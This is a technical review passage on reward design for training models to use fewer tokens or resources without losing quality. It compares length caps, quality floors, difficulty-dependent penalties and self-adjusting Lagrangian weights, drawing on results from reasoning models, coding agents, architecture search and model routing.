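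Even a stable run can lose accuracy at first. Average length during training fell quickly from about 6,000 tokens to 2,000, and accuracy recovered only after the length had settled. A developer who stopped the run during the initial fall could wrongly conclude that the cap had permanently damaged the model.

Wu and colleagues used easier problems and looser caps to shorten the answers of six Qwen3 models by 23% to 47% on AIME 2025 without lowering average accuracy. But three of the larger models solved one or two fewer of the 30 problems when given eight attempts at each. A model can therefore lose variety in the solutions it can find even when its average accuracy doesn't fall.

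### A moving budget that pays zero

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *HMPO*, give zero reward to about half of all correct answers, yet report almost no loss of accuracy. Their budget B is the median length of the correct answers in the current group. The reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} \min\left(1,\ \cos\left(\dfrac{\pi L}{2B}\right) + 0.8\right) & \text{if correct and } L < B \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

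The reward is close to a step, although Zheng and colleagues describe it as a smooth decay. Every correct answer shorter than about 87% of the budget earns 1. As length increases further, the reward declines to 0.8 just below the budget and drops to 0 at the budget.

Unlike ExpThink's record, the median is computed from the model's current answers. Whenever a group contains correct answers of different lengths, at least one falls below the median and earns a reward, so the target stays achievable. On hard problems, a group may contain only one correct answer. Its length is then the median, so it earns zero and the model learns nothing from the group. This avoids reinforcing a lone short guess, but it also discards a rare correct answer.

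Training on mathematics alone, Zheng and colleagues tested three Qwen3.5 models on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science, code and following instructions:

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Reduction in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9B | 82.8% | 82.8% | 46% |
| 35B | 86.2% | 85.5% | 42% |
| 122B | 88.2% | 88.1% | 19% |

Early stopping accounts for much of this stability. On the 9B model, AIME 2025 accuracy was 85.2% before training and 84.6% at step 16, then dropped sharply after step 20. The reward keeps favouring shorter answers because about half of the correct ones are always at or above the median length. RecGPT-Mobile's budget also depends on the model's own outputs, but it has a fixed minimum.

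One of Zheng and colleagues' tests points in the opposite direction from ExpThink's. They replaced the multiplicative reward with an additive one, which gives 1 for a correct answer over the budget and up to 2 for a shorter one. Long correct answers earn about half as much as short ones, much as they do under ExpThink's default. Average accuracy was 80.8%, against 82.8% when long correct answers earned zero. The difference may be noise, since they compared the two versions at step 16 of training even though the versions improve at different speeds. But the result suggests that zero reward for long correct answers need not be harmful when the budget is reachable and training is brief.

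A fixed budget of 12,000 tokens was safe but not very useful. Accuracy was 82.1% after 40 steps, but tokens fell by only 12% because many answers already fit within the budget.

Caps that are far too tight substantially reduce accuracy. Zheng and colleagues also reproduced ThinkPrune, a method that lowers its cap in rounds, originally from 4,000 tokens to 3,000 and then 2,000. Their two smaller models lost between 11 and 22 points on AIME 2025 and 2026. Before training, those models averaged 19,000 to 25,000 tokens on these problems, so the limits suited them poorly. Zheng and colleagues note that checking accuracy every 20 steps was too infrequent to catch the decline in time.

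### A free allowance and a gentle charge

The coding agent *FrogNano* avoids a sharp drop in reward altogether. A completed, successful run that writes n tokens earns

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } n \le N \\ 1 - \alpha \ln(n/N) & \text{if } n > N \end{cases}$$

where N is the free allowance and α sets the strength of the charge. Failed runs earn zero. Each doubling beyond the allowance costs the same amount, about 0.69α. With α = 0.1, for example, a successful run earns 0.93 at twice the allowance and 0.77 at ten times. An extra thousand tokens therefore matters less on a long run than on a short one, which suits software tasks that differ greatly in size.

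The agent faces hard limits on context, turns and time. A run that solves the task but hits one of these limits earns 0.5, so it still ranks above a failure. Before applying the length penalty, the program also discards groups in which every run succeeds or every run fails, so the penalty cannot dominate training on easy tasks.

The team added the penalty in the third of five rounds of training, after reasoning had grown long enough to slow training down. The penalty limited further growth in reasoning length without noticeably lowering performance. The share of tasks solved on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, rose from 53.1% after the second round to 61.5% after the fifth. New training tasks in each round probably drove that improvement, so the scores don't isolate the penalty's effect on performance.

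### Hard and soft limits in architecture search

Researchers compared hard and soft cost limits years before reasoning models existed. In *MnasNet* (2018), a controller trained by reinforcement learning designed image-recognition networks for mobile phones. For a network with accuracy Q, latency t and target latency t₀, the reward was

$$R = Q \times \left(\frac{t}{t_0}\right)^w$$

The hard version set w to 0 for networks within the target and −1 for slower ones. This was a steep penalty rather than a strict limit, since a network 10% over the target still kept 91% of its reward. The soft version used w = −0.07 for all networks, so the same network kept 99%. The researchers chose −0.07 because doubling latency typically raised accuracy by about 5%, and at that exponent the latency penalty cancels the accuracy gain.

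With the hard limit, the controller concentrated on fast networks to avoid the penalty. With the soft limit, it explored a wider range around the 75-millisecond target, including networks below 40 milliseconds and above 110, so one search could produce several good trade-offs between accuracy and speed. The best-known result reached 75.2% accuracy at 78 milliseconds, slightly over the target.

Both versions caused trouble when a developer needed a particular latency. Bender, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?*, found that the soft reward typically took seven searches with different exponents to hit the target. If the hard reward was too steep, the controller chose networks near 75 milliseconds when the target was about 85, because it sampled designs at random and a margin made it less likely to exceed the limit. A language model trained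 with a strict token cap also samples its answers, so staying well below the cap would also make it less likely to exceed the limit.

Their replacement penalises distance from the target in either direction:

$$R = Q - \beta\left|\frac{t}{t_0} - 1\right|$$

With a target of 84 milliseconds, this reward produced networks averaging 84.1 milliseconds, compared with 79.5 under the soft reward, at about the same accuracy. Bender and colleagues justify penalising fast networks by noting that larger ones are usually more accurate. That argument does not apply well to answer length, where the same formula would penalise a short correct answer and encourage padding.

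In *TabNAS*, Yang, Bender and colleagues (2022) found that this reward could also fail, because the controller chose each layer's size independently. In their example, a network has two layers of size 2, 3 or 4 and may have at most 25 parameters. The best design has a first layer of 4 and a second of 2. But a first layer of 4 breaks the limit with two of the three possible second layers, so the controller learns to avoid that size before finding the combination that works.

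Their solution is to discard any design over the limit without learning from it, and to correct the update for the designs left out. Wu and colleagues tried something similar with language models, leaving every answer over the cap out of the update, whether right or wrong. After about 200 steps, the model began producing overlong answers that were mostly wrong, since training no longer discouraged them. An architecture search can reject an oversized network before anyone uses it, but a language model has already used the tokens by the time its answer proves too long.

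## Where should the floor be set?

A floor that is too high rejects cheaper outputs that users would have accepted, and it may reject everything. A floor that is too low lets training lower quality until the outputs barely pass. Suppose an output earns 1 − 0.5C if its quality reaches the floor and nothing otherwise, and the model chooses among the four behaviours used earlier:

| Floor | Best choice | Quality | Cost |
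|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | None (all fail) | – | – |
| 0.90 | Thorough | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 0.80 | Sound | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| 0.50 | Hasty | 0.55 | 0.10 |

If users are content with a quality of 0.8, a floor of 0.90 doubles the resources used for an improvement they don't need, while a floor of 0.50 results in hasty work below the quality they want. With a floor of 0.97, every output earns zero reward, so GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from.

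### Settling just above the floor

This reward doesn't increase with quality above the floor, so any saving that keeps an output above the floor raises the reward. How close the model gets to the floor depends on how well it can control quality. Suppose the floor is 0.8 and quality varies around its average with a standard deviation of 0.05. The cost C is 0.2 at an average quality of 0.80 and rises by 0.04 for each further 0.01. If a passing output gets a reward of 1 − λC and a failing one gets 0, the expected reward at λ = 0.5 is highest at an average quality of about 0.875, where 7% of outputs fail. At λ = 1, the best average is about 0.845, and 18% fail. A larger weight on cost therefore shrinks the safety margin even though the floor is unchanged.

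If the reward still increases with quality above the floor, the model has a reason to exceed the floor. But if a passing output earns Q − λC, the thorough output earns more than the sound one only while λ is below 0.25, the same limit as under the plain additive reward.

### Judging one output or one prompt

A per-output floor applies to each finished answer, while a per-prompt floor applies to a group of answers and removes the penalty from the whole group if too small a share of them is correct.

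A per-prompt floor can protect the success rate, which a per-output gate does not. In an earlier example, a short attempt succeeded 75% of the time at a cost of 0.2, and a long one succeeded 90% of the time at a cost of 1.0. With a per-output gate and λ = 0.5, training favours the short attempt. With a per-prompt floor of 80% added, a model that makes only short attempts falls below the floor, so the penalty stops and long attempts earn more on average. Training should then settle near the floor again, this time a floor on reliability, with a mixture of about two-thirds short attempts and one-third long ones.

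A group of 16 answers gives only a rough estimate of the success rate. A model that succeeds 75% of the time gets at least 13 of the 16 right in 40% of groups, which meets an 80% floor. The penalty would therefore apply too often, and the true success rate could settle below 80%.

### Penalising length only when the group succeeds

Ning, Kuo and Gomes (2025), in *Learning When to Stop*, trained a 1-billion-parameter model that reasons without writing words. At each step the model takes its own last internal state as its next input, then decides whether to continue. A correct answer earns 1. If the share of correct answers in the group reaches a cutoff, each correct answer's reward also changes by

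$$-0.0001 \times \frac{L-\bar L}{L_{\max}-L_{\min}}$$

where L̄, L_max and L_min are the average, longest and shortest lengths among the correct answers. Below the cutoff the sign reverses and the weight rises to 0.1, so longer correct answers earn more. Every run used a cutoff of 1, which means that the penalty applied only when the whole group was correct.

Ning and colleagues centred the length term to average zero across the correct answers, so that the model could raise a group's total reward only by getting more answers right. They found that the penalty alone could still lower accuracy by shortening reasoning, so they added the reward for longer answers. Centring gave little protection, probably because GRPO already subtracts the group's mean reward. When every answer is correct, centring the penalty therefore doesn't change any advantage.

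Even the strictest cutoff, 1, gave mixed results. A version of the model that had always used the same number of reasoning steps went from 8 reasoning tokens to 3.8 and kept its accuracy (49.7% before, 50.1% after). Another version, whose reasoning had varied in length, went from 10.3 tokens to 3.9, and its accuracy fell from 51.4% to 48.1%. A cutoff of 1 removes the penalty only after a wrong answer has appeared in the group, and by then training may already have made the reasoning too short. Ning and colleagues tried no other cutoff, so a lower one might have reduced accuracy further or not at all.

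### A gradual threshold for coding agents

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Doing More with Less Tokens*, trained agents to fix problems in real software projects. They calculate separate advantages for success and efficiency, and give the efficiency advantage a weight of

$$w = \lambda \cdot \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{p-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0,\,1\right)$$

where p is the share of 16 attempts that solve the task and τ is the floor. With τ = 0.6, efficiency counts for nothing when 60% of attempts or fewer succeed, half its full weight at 80%, and its full weight at 100%. A second safeguard stops a solved attempt from getting a negative advantage, or an unsolved one from getting a positive advantage.

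The table shows average results over three seeds on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, for a model with 4 billion parameters:

| Training | Tasks solved | Tokens per task (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.8% | 4.5 |
| Success only | 37.4% | 6.8 |
| Efficiency with both safeguards | 40.0% | 4.5 |
| Efficiency without the per-prompt floor | 36.0% | 3.8 |
| Efficiency with neither safeguard | 29.2% | 2.1 |

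Removing the floor saved another 16% of tokens but lost 4 points. Without either safeguard, the agent solved fewer tasks than it had before training. Floors between 0.5 and 0.6 worked best. For a stronger 35-billion-parameter model, Li, Jiang and colleagues raised the floor to 0.8 and cut λ from 0.3 to 0.1. A stronger model reaches any given floor on more tasks, so a floor that suits a weak model can put most of a strong model's training under the penalty.

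The gradual increase also limits the harm from noisy estimates. A model that solves a task half the time has a 23% chance of solving it in at least 10 of 16 attempts, enough to switch on the efficiency weight, but 10 successes produce only 6% of the full weight.

### Kimi K2.5's conditional budget

The technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026), from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, describes an abrupt version of the same rule. Each problem has a fixed token budget, set at the start of training to a chosen percentile of the lengths of correct answers. If the group's average accuracy is below a threshold, the budget has no effect. Once accuracy reaches the threshold, an answer over the budget gets no reward, even if it is correct.

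The budget applies only in alternate phases of training. In the other phases, the model can write up to the maximum length and earns its reward for correctness alone. Moonshot added these phases because models trained under rigid budgets kept their reasoning short on hard problems, even when they had more tokens available. The unlimited phases should also counter the tendency to settle at the accuracy threshold, since they reward every gain above it.

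On an earlier model, Kimi K2 Thinking, the scheme shortened output by 25% to 30% with negligible effect on performance. Training on mathematics and programming alone also shortened answers to science and general-knowledge questions. These results are for the whole scheme, so they don't show how much the accuracy threshold contributed.

A developer can also suspend the penalty based on accuracy across many prompts. In *AALC* (2025), the length reward stays inactive while accuracy on a validation set is well below a scheduled target, and takes effect smoothly as accuracy approaches it. *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Reasoning* (2025) instead limits the share of groups in each batch that receive a length penalty, and reports that accuracy was hard to maintain when that share was too large. A floor on overall accuracy can hide failures on particular prompts, because success rates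 of 95% and 45% average to a respectable 70%.

### Matching the pressure to the difficulty

*CODA* uses two thresholds on the group's success rate, one to discourage length on easy prompts and the other to encourage it on hard ones. If c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = c\,\bigl[1 + (0.2\,w_{\text{hard}} - 0.2\,w_{\text{easy}})\,\mathrm{sigmoid}(z)\bigr]$$

where z is the answer's length in standard deviations from the group's mean. The easy weight, w_easy, rises from 0 at a success rate of 75% to 1 at 100%. The hard weight, w_hard, rises from 0 at 25% to 1 as the success rate approaches zero. Between the two thresholds, only correctness counts. A correct answer of average length therefore earns 0.90 if the whole group is correct, 0.95 if 14 of 16 answers are, 1 if half are, and 1.05 if only two are.

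With an 8-billion-parameter model, this reward removed tokens mainly where they weren't needed. On SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic problems, the average answer fell from 812 tokens under plain GRPO to 203, and accuracy stayed at 92.9%. On AIME 2025, the average fell only from 7,389 to 7,275, with accuracy of 22.9% against 22.1%. Over eight benchmarks, CODA matched GRPO's accuracy (65.6% against 65.5%) with 16% fewer tokens. A length penalty that ignored difficulty cut tokens by 22%, but its accuracy was 64.4%. Doubling the strength of CODA's easy-side penalty to 0.4 lowered the rate of correct answers during training.

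The bonus for length has to depend on correctness because most answers to a hard prompt are wrong. If wrong answers could also receive it, then in a group with no correct answers, only length would affect the reward, and training would favour the longest wrong answer. CODA tested this by giving the bonus to wrong answers too. Outputs on AIME 2025 became much longer, but accuracy did not improve. When only correct answers received the bonus, its effect was modest. Answers on AIME were not longer than under GRPO, and changing the size of the bonus barely changed the results. Exempting hard prompts from the penalty probably helped more than rewarding length.

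### Comparing with a baseline

A fixed success rate makes a poor floor when tasks differ in difficulty. A floor of 60% lets an agent that solves 95% of simple bugs drop by 35 points, and it is out of reach on complex changes that the agent solves 40% of the time. Weinberger and Hozez (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents*, propose a *non-inferiority floor*, which limits how far performance may fall below that of the existing system. A controller would adjust the agent's effort, tool use and stopping point to minimise expected cost, subject to

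$$P_{\text{new}}(\text{success} \mid z) \ge P_{\text{baseline}}(\text{success} \mid z) - \delta$$

where z is a kind of task and δ is the largest acceptable loss. With δ at 2 points, the floors in this example are 93% for simple bugs and 38% for complex changes. The controller can't look efficient by abandoning difficult tasks early, because its success rate on those tasks would fall below the baseline.

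The floor has to hold separately for each kind of task. Suppose 900 tasks are simple, 100 are complex, and the baseline solves 95% and 40% of them, or 89.5% overall. A controller that halved success on the complex tasks would still solve 87.5% overall, so it would pass a single floor that allows an overall drop of 2 points. Weinberger and Hozez saw a small example of uneven harm when they told an agent to make the smallest sufficient change and then stop. The instruction did no measurable harm on well-specified tasks. On an ambiguous task, the agent failed in three runs out of five, compared with none out of five under the ordinary prompt, because it stopped before reading a file of requirements.

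They have not yet tested the controller, but their other experiments suggest that a small δ would be hard to verify. In tests of whether exploring several solutions helps, the baseline already succeeded 96.5% of the time, and they could detect only differences above about 2.8 percentage points. In a smaller experiment, reducing the agent's reasoning effort lowered cost by 75%, and all 15 runs succeeded. With so few runs, though, the true success rate could be as low as 82% at 95% confidence.

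### A floor that moves with the model

A baseline measured before training may become too easy to meet as the model improves. In *DiffusionRVGE*, Wang and Pang (2026) describe this problem in training an image generator to draw requested text correctly. Their floor protects picture quality while the generator is rewarded for text accuracy. The experiment doesn't involve resource use, but quality needs the same kind of protection when a model is rewarded for efficiency.

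Training on text accuracy alone raised it from 0.59 to 0.98, but often replaced the requested scene with large text on a plain background. Wang and Pang first added a fixed floor, two points above the original model's score on PickScore, which predicts how much people will like an image. The scenes survived, but text accuracy stopped at 0.93. Wang and Pang explain that once typical quality passed the reference, the floor no longer had any effect. They replaced it with a floor relative to the other images for the same prompt:

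$$R = T + 10 \cdot \min(0,\ q - \bar q + m)$$

Here T is text accuracy, q is the image's quality, q̄ is the average quality in its group of 24, and m is a margin. Quality is the sum of three automatic scores: ClipScore, HPSv2.1, and PickScore (divided by 26). An image loses reward if its quality is more than m below the group's average. The average rises as the model improves, so images more than m below it keep losing reward.

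Wang and Pang loosened the margin in stages, first to establish good scenes and then to leave more room for accurate text:

| Updates | Margin m | Deduction for an image 0.05 below average |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 40 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 40 to 100 | 0.03 | 0.2 |
| 100 to 150 | 0.06 | 0 |

Text accuracy runs from 0 to 1, so the first deduction is worth half the scale. The different ways of protecting quality produced these results:

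| Protection for picture quality | Text accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.98 |
| PickScore added to the reward | About 0.85 |
| Fixed floor | 0.93 |
| Relative floor, margin of 0.06 from the start | 0.95 |
| Relative floor, margin loosened in stages | 0.97 |

With the staged margin, PickScore on a separate set of prompts was 22.17, close to the original model's 22.34 and well above the 20.32 from training on text alone. The score on GenEval, which tests whether an image contains the right objects in the right arrangement, still fell from 0.63 to 0.51, compared with 0.15 after training on text alone. Training that started with the loose margin reached 0.95 within 40 updates, but the images converged on a signboard template that the quality scores did not penalise.

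The explanation for the fixed floor's failure seems incomplete. If the floor had no effect, text accuracy would be the only reward and should have kept rising. The reference was also hard to reach, since even a model trained on PickScore alone gained only 1.65 points on the separate prompts, so the fixed floor may have held text accuracy back before quality reached the reference. The comparison also rests on single runs of different lengths, so chance or extra training could explain part of the gap between 0.93 and 0.97.

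Unlike a fixed floor, a group-relative floor doesn't help when every image in a group loses the same amount of quality, because the average falls with them and the deductions stay the same. A developer can guard against this by also keeping an absolute minimum, or by regularly comparing outputs with the original model's.

### Calibrating a floor on held-out data

When quality is a graded score, a developer can choose a per-output floor as follows:

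1. Collect outputs for prompts that are not in the training set. Include easy and hard prompts, and some unusually cheap outputs, because training will make those more common.
2. Ask people, or a slower and more reliable test, to label each output acceptable or unacceptable without seeing its cost or quality score.
3. Score the same outputs with the checker that training will use.
4. Decide how much each kind of error costs.
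5. Count the errors at each candidate floor and choose the floor with the lowest total cost.
6. Repeat the count on a second held-out set, separately for each kind of task.

When the checker wrongly passes an output, it rewards bad work. Bad work often uses few resources, so it may even earn the highest reward in its group. A low error rate doesn't prevent this on hard prompts. If the checker passes 5% of unacceptable outputs, there is a 56% chance that at least one will pass in a group of 16 unacceptable outputs, and if only one passes, it gets an advantage of about 3.9. When the checker wrongly fails an output, it discourages acceptable work and pushes the model to use more resources than it needs.

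This example uses 200 held-out outputs, of which 120 are acceptable and 80 are not. Each wrongly failed output has a weight of 1. The last three columns give the weighted total of errors when each wrongly passed output has a weight of 0.5, 3 or 10.

| Floor | Wrongly passed | Wrongly failed | Total at 0.5 | Total at 3 | Total at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 24 | 6 | **18** | 78 | 246 |
| 0.7 | 10 | 18 | 23 | **48** | 118 |
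| 0.8 | 3 | 45 | 46.5 | 54 | **75** |

If a bad answer costs a user $3 to fix and an unnecessarily long one costs $1 extra to produce, the best of these floors is 0.7. Where errors are dangerous, 0.8 is better, although it rejects more than a third of the acceptable work. A developer who uses 0.8 should also check how many groups still contain a passing output. If few do, easier prompts or partial credit can help.

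The second held-out set matters because a threshold can fit chance patterns in one sample. In Weinberger and Hozez's data, asking an agent to explore several solutions seemed to raise success on hard tasks by 4.8 points. The gain was only 0.4 points on held-out runs, because the tasks they had classed as hard were no longer hard in those runs.

A short training run can then test the chosen floor against slightly higher and lower ones, with fresh labels on the trained model's outputs. A score that combines quality and token use can mislead here, as intelligence per token did for ExpThink. Li, Jiang and colleagues divide the percentage of tasks solved by √(1 + C), where C is the average number of tokens in millions. Their agent with neither safeguard solves far fewer tasks than the full method but gets nearly the same score, 16.6 compared with 17.1.

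## Can the weight on cost adjust itself to hold average quality?

A developer can set a target for average quality and let a program adjust the weight on cost during training. The program raises the weight while quality is above the target and lowers it when quality falls short. This can hold the average, but good results on some requests can still make up for bad results on others.

### The price of lost quality

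The problem is to find the policy π with the lowest expected cost among those whose expected quality is at least q:

$$\min_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[C] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[Q] \ge q$$

The usual method folds the constraint into a single expression, the *Lagrangian*:

$$L(\pi,\kappa) = \mathbb{E}[C] + \kappa\,(q - \mathbb{E}[Q])$$

The multiplier κ, which is never negative, is the current price of lost quality, in units of cost. For a fixed κ, the policy that minimises L is the one that maximises κQ − C on average. Dividing by κ gives Q − λC with λ = 1/κ, which is the additive reward. The new part is the rule that sets the price:

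$$\kappa \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\ \kappa + \eta\,(q - \bar Q)\bigr)$$

Here Q̄ is the average quality of the latest batch of outputs, and η is a step size.

Suppose the target is 0.80, η is 0.4, and the model always adopts whichever of the four behaviours used earlier is best at the current price. The first three updates are:

| Update | Price κ | Weight λ = 1/κ | Best behaviour | Quality | New price |
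|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 1.18 | Hasty | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 1.05 | Hasty | 0.55 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 1.05 | 0.95 | Sound | 0.85 | 1.03 |

The price then falls by 0.02 with each update. At 0.99, hasty work becomes the best choice again, and the next update raises the price to 1.09. From then on, the model repeats a cycle of five updates of sound work followed by one of hasty work. Its average quality is exactly 0.80, and its average cost is 0.35.

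From the price near 1, the developer can also see how much a slightly stricter target would raise the average cost. Raising the target from 0.80 to 0.81 raises the lowest possible average cost from 0.35 to 0.36. Above 0.85, the model has to mix in thorough work, and each further 0.01 of quality raises the lowest possible average cost by 0.04.

### What the theory guarantees

Mathematicians model such problems as *constrained Markov decision processes*. In a Markov decision process, the next state depends only on the current state and the chosen action. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) covers a single controller that minimises one cost while keeping others within limits.

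The main theoretical question is whether the right price leads to the true optimum. At any price, the lowest value of the Lagrangian is a lower bound on the cost of every policy that meets the target. The *duality gap* is the difference between the lowest cost of such a policy and the highest of these bounds. In the example, the highest bound is 0.35, at a price of 1. If the model must always use one behaviour, the lowest-cost option that meets the target is sound work, at 0.40, so the gap is 0.05. If it can mix sound and hasty work, the lowest cost is 0.35 and the gap disappears.

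Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove that the same holds in general, on three conditions:

- The rewards are bounded.
- Some policy exceeds the target with room to spare. If the target were 0.97, which none of the four behaviours reaches, the price would rise for ever.
- The policy can be any probability distribution over actions.

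The proof relies on the fact that any two policies can be mixed into a third whose long-run behaviour is a weighted average of theirs, so the frontier of average quality and average cost never curves inward. A neural network can only approximate an arbitrary policy, but Paternain and colleagues show that the resulting gap is at most proportional to the approximation error.

They also show that the price update gets close to the optimum but may not reach it. How close it gets depends on the step size and on how well training finds the best policy at each price. Finding that policy is difficult for a large language model, which usually takes only one small training step between price updates. Another difficulty is that λ cancels under GRPO in groups where every answer is correct, so lowering it has no effect on those groups until it reaches zero.

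The guarantee can also fail when the environment is uncertain. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example where a policy must perform well across a range of possible environments and the duality gap is no longer zero.

### Why policies randomise and training oscillates

The best policy may have to choose at random, as in the mixture of sound and hasty work. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (1989) proves that with K constraints on long-run averages and finitely many states, some optimal policy randomises in at most K states. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* (1996) proves a similar limit when later rewards count for less.

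A weight on cost does not by itself produce the right mixture of sound and hasty work. At a weight of 1, sound work, hasty work and every mixture of the two earn the same reward. At any other weight, either sound work or hasty work alone earns the most. The update therefore tends to swing between policies.

Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, show this with an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, and as much of the remaining time as possible at a point between them. No fixed weights on the two regions produce this behavior. If one region's weight is above 1 and above the other's, the agent stays there. If both are below 1, it spends half its time at the middle point, which leaves too little for the two regions. If both are 1, every policy earns the same reward. When Calvo-Fullana and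 colleagues adjusted the weights during training, the agent met its targets on average over time, although the individual policies did not.

The policy also lagged behind the weight. In one run, a weight passed 1 after about 382,000 rounds, but the policy didn't switch until about 390,000. The weight kept rising in the meantime, which made the swings larger.

A developer therefore can't safely stop training at an arbitrary step and release the latest model. In the example, one checkpoint in six would produce hasty work. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead train a policy that takes the weights as an input, and keep updating the weights while the system is in use. Averaging the policies from the whole run would also work, but storing them all is impractical for large networks. A developer could approximate that average by keeping just two checkpoints, one on each side of the target, and dividing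 requests between them.

### What an average can hide

Suppose 80% of requests are easy and 20% are hard, and a model can do short or long work on each. Short work costs 0.1 and has a quality of 0.85 on easy requests and 0.30 on hard ones. Long work raises quality to 0.95 on easy requests at a cost of 0.3, and to 0.80 on hard requests at a cost of 2.1. The cheapest ways to meet three different requirements are:

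| Requirement | Easy requests | Hard requests | Average quality | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of at least 0.82 | Long (0.95) | Short (0.30) | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| At most 10% of outputs below 0.80 | Short (0.85) | Half long, half short | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| At least 0.80 in each group | Short (0.85) | Long (0.80) | 0.84 | 0.50 |

With the average target, the model improves the easy requests, which were already good enough, because quality is cheaper to buy there.

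*Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma, 2026) gives a starker example. A cheap model is right on 99% of requests, and all its errors fall on one type of question about medication interactions. A target of 99% average quality permits sending every request to this model, including all the questions it gets wrong.

Like Weinberger and Hozez, they recommend a separate floor for each group. In the Lagrangian, each floor has its own multiplier, which rises only when that group's quality is below the floor. The developer has to decide which groups matter and measure quality in each one. Measurements are noisy for small groups, and good outputs can still offset bad ones in a group's average.

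A limit on the share of failures prevents excellent outputs from making up for unacceptable ones. In a simulation by Paternain and colleagues, an agent under such a limit had to avoid an unsafe bridge with 99% probability, and it learned to take the longer, safe route. But the permitted failures can all fall on one group. And when the checker only marks answers right or wrong, limiting failures is the same as setting an average target. Where failure is unacceptable, Elbakoury and colleagues suggest a fixed rule that always sends the protected requests to the strongest model.

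The way a developer states the target matters too, because a target that sounds strict can allow many more errors. If the strongest model is 99% accurate, a target of 95% of its score permits an accuracy of 94.05%, so the error rate could rise from 1% to 5.95%.

### A threshold rule for choosing models

For a router, the Lagrangian leads to a simple rule. Once the price is fixed, the router can treat each request separately and pick the model with the lowest value of c − κq, where c is the model's cost and q its expected quality on that request. With a cheap model A and an expensive model B, it should choose B when

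$$\frac{q_B - q_A}{c_B - c_A} \ge \frac{1}{\kappa}$$

Elbakoury and colleagues derive this rule, which selects the upgrades that add the most quality per dollar. When the two sides are equal, the router may have to choose at random to meet the target exactly.

A fixed quality cutoff can raise average quality less than the threshold rule does for the same money. In an example from Elbakoury and colleagues, upgrading one type of request raises quality from 0.79 to 0.80, and upgrading another type at the same price raises it from 0.81 to 1.00. A cutoff at 0.80 upgrades only the first type and gains 0.01. With the budget for one upgrade, the threshold rule upgrades the second type and gains 0.19. They call the cutoff generally suboptimal, which is true if only the average matters. If every request needs a quality of at least 0.80, the cutoff gives the right result.

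The rule also saves little if the router can't predict which requests the cheap model will get wrong. Suppose the cheap model is right 90% of the time, the expensive one 99%, and the target is 98%. Such a router has to send 88.9% of requests to the expensive model. Even if that model costs 25 times as much, routing cuts the bill by only about 11%.

### LAMaS and the accuracy floor

Shi, Zheng and Lou (2026), in *LAMaS*, apply a self-adjusting price to systems in which several language-model agents work on one question. Their main aim is to reduce latency, which depends on the longest chain of calls that have to wait for one another. The reward is

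$$R = \kappa\,\frac{S}{S_0} - \lambda_t T - \lambda_c C$$

where S is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, S₀ is the accuracy floor, T is time in seconds and C is the fee in dollars. The weights on time and fees stay fixed, while κ rises when a batch's accuracy is below the floor. Shi and colleagues set the floor to the validation accuracy of the same system trained without a latency penalty.

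| Benchmark | No latency penalty | LAMaS | Latency penalty without a floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 93.6%, 15.8 s | 93.7%, 11.7 s | 91.9%, 15.5 s |
| HumanEval | 95.7%, 35.6 s | 95.4%, 21.0 s | 93.1%, 31.8 s |
| MATH | 53.2%, 35.3 s | 53.3%, 28.4 s | 52.0%, 34.3 s |
| MMLU-Pro | 66.3%, 22.5 s | 66.3%, 14.8 s | 60.9%, 20.9 s |

LAMaS cut latency by 19% to 41% and kept accuracy within 0.3 points. The version without a floor lost accuracy on every benchmark, but it also lacked two other parts of the system. One concentrates the latency penalty on the calls that delay the answer, and the other stops work early when the agents already agree. The comparison therefore can't show how much the floor contributed.

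The self-adjustment probably contributed little. The penalty weight starts at 1.0 with a step size of 0.01, and there are only about 33 updates in training on HumanEval. Even if accuracy had stayed ten points below the floor throughout, the weight would have risen by only about 3%. On GSM8K, with about 264 updates, it would have risen by 28%.

A test with different floors also suggests that the weight had not settled. On MMLU-Pro, Shi and colleagues raised the floor from 95% to 105% of the reference accuracy, or by six to seven points if the reference was close to the 66.3% in the table. Accuracy rose by only 1.7 points, from 65.4% to 67.1%, so the system exceeded the lowest floor but missed the highest.

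### Self-adjusting weights on reasoning length

Recent work on reasoning models often reverses the problem by maximising accuracy subject to a limit on average length. *LACONIC* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) raises λ when the average answer length in a batch exceeds a budget B and lowers it otherwise. *Leash* (2025) uses the same kind of update. Arm A5 of RecGPT-Mobile also adjusts its weight to control length, not quality.

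Liu and colleagues found that the textbook version, which uses the cost (L − B)/B, was unstable. Training with it soon produced extremely short, useless answers. They attribute this collapse to the cost, which keeps falling as answers get shorter and so rewards shorter answers whenever λ is positive. GRPO would make this worse because it cancels λ in all-correct groups. The reward later recovered, but the final model was less accurate than LACONIC (47.4% against 48.3%) and used more tokens (3,281 against 2,119).

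LACONIC makes two changes. Answers within the budget all have a cost of zero, and λ can't exceed

$$\Lambda = \frac{B}{L_{\max} - B}$$

where L_max is the maximum length. Below this ceiling, a long correct answer always earns more than a short wrong one. For a budget of 1,500 tokens and a maximum of 4,000, the ceiling is 0.6.

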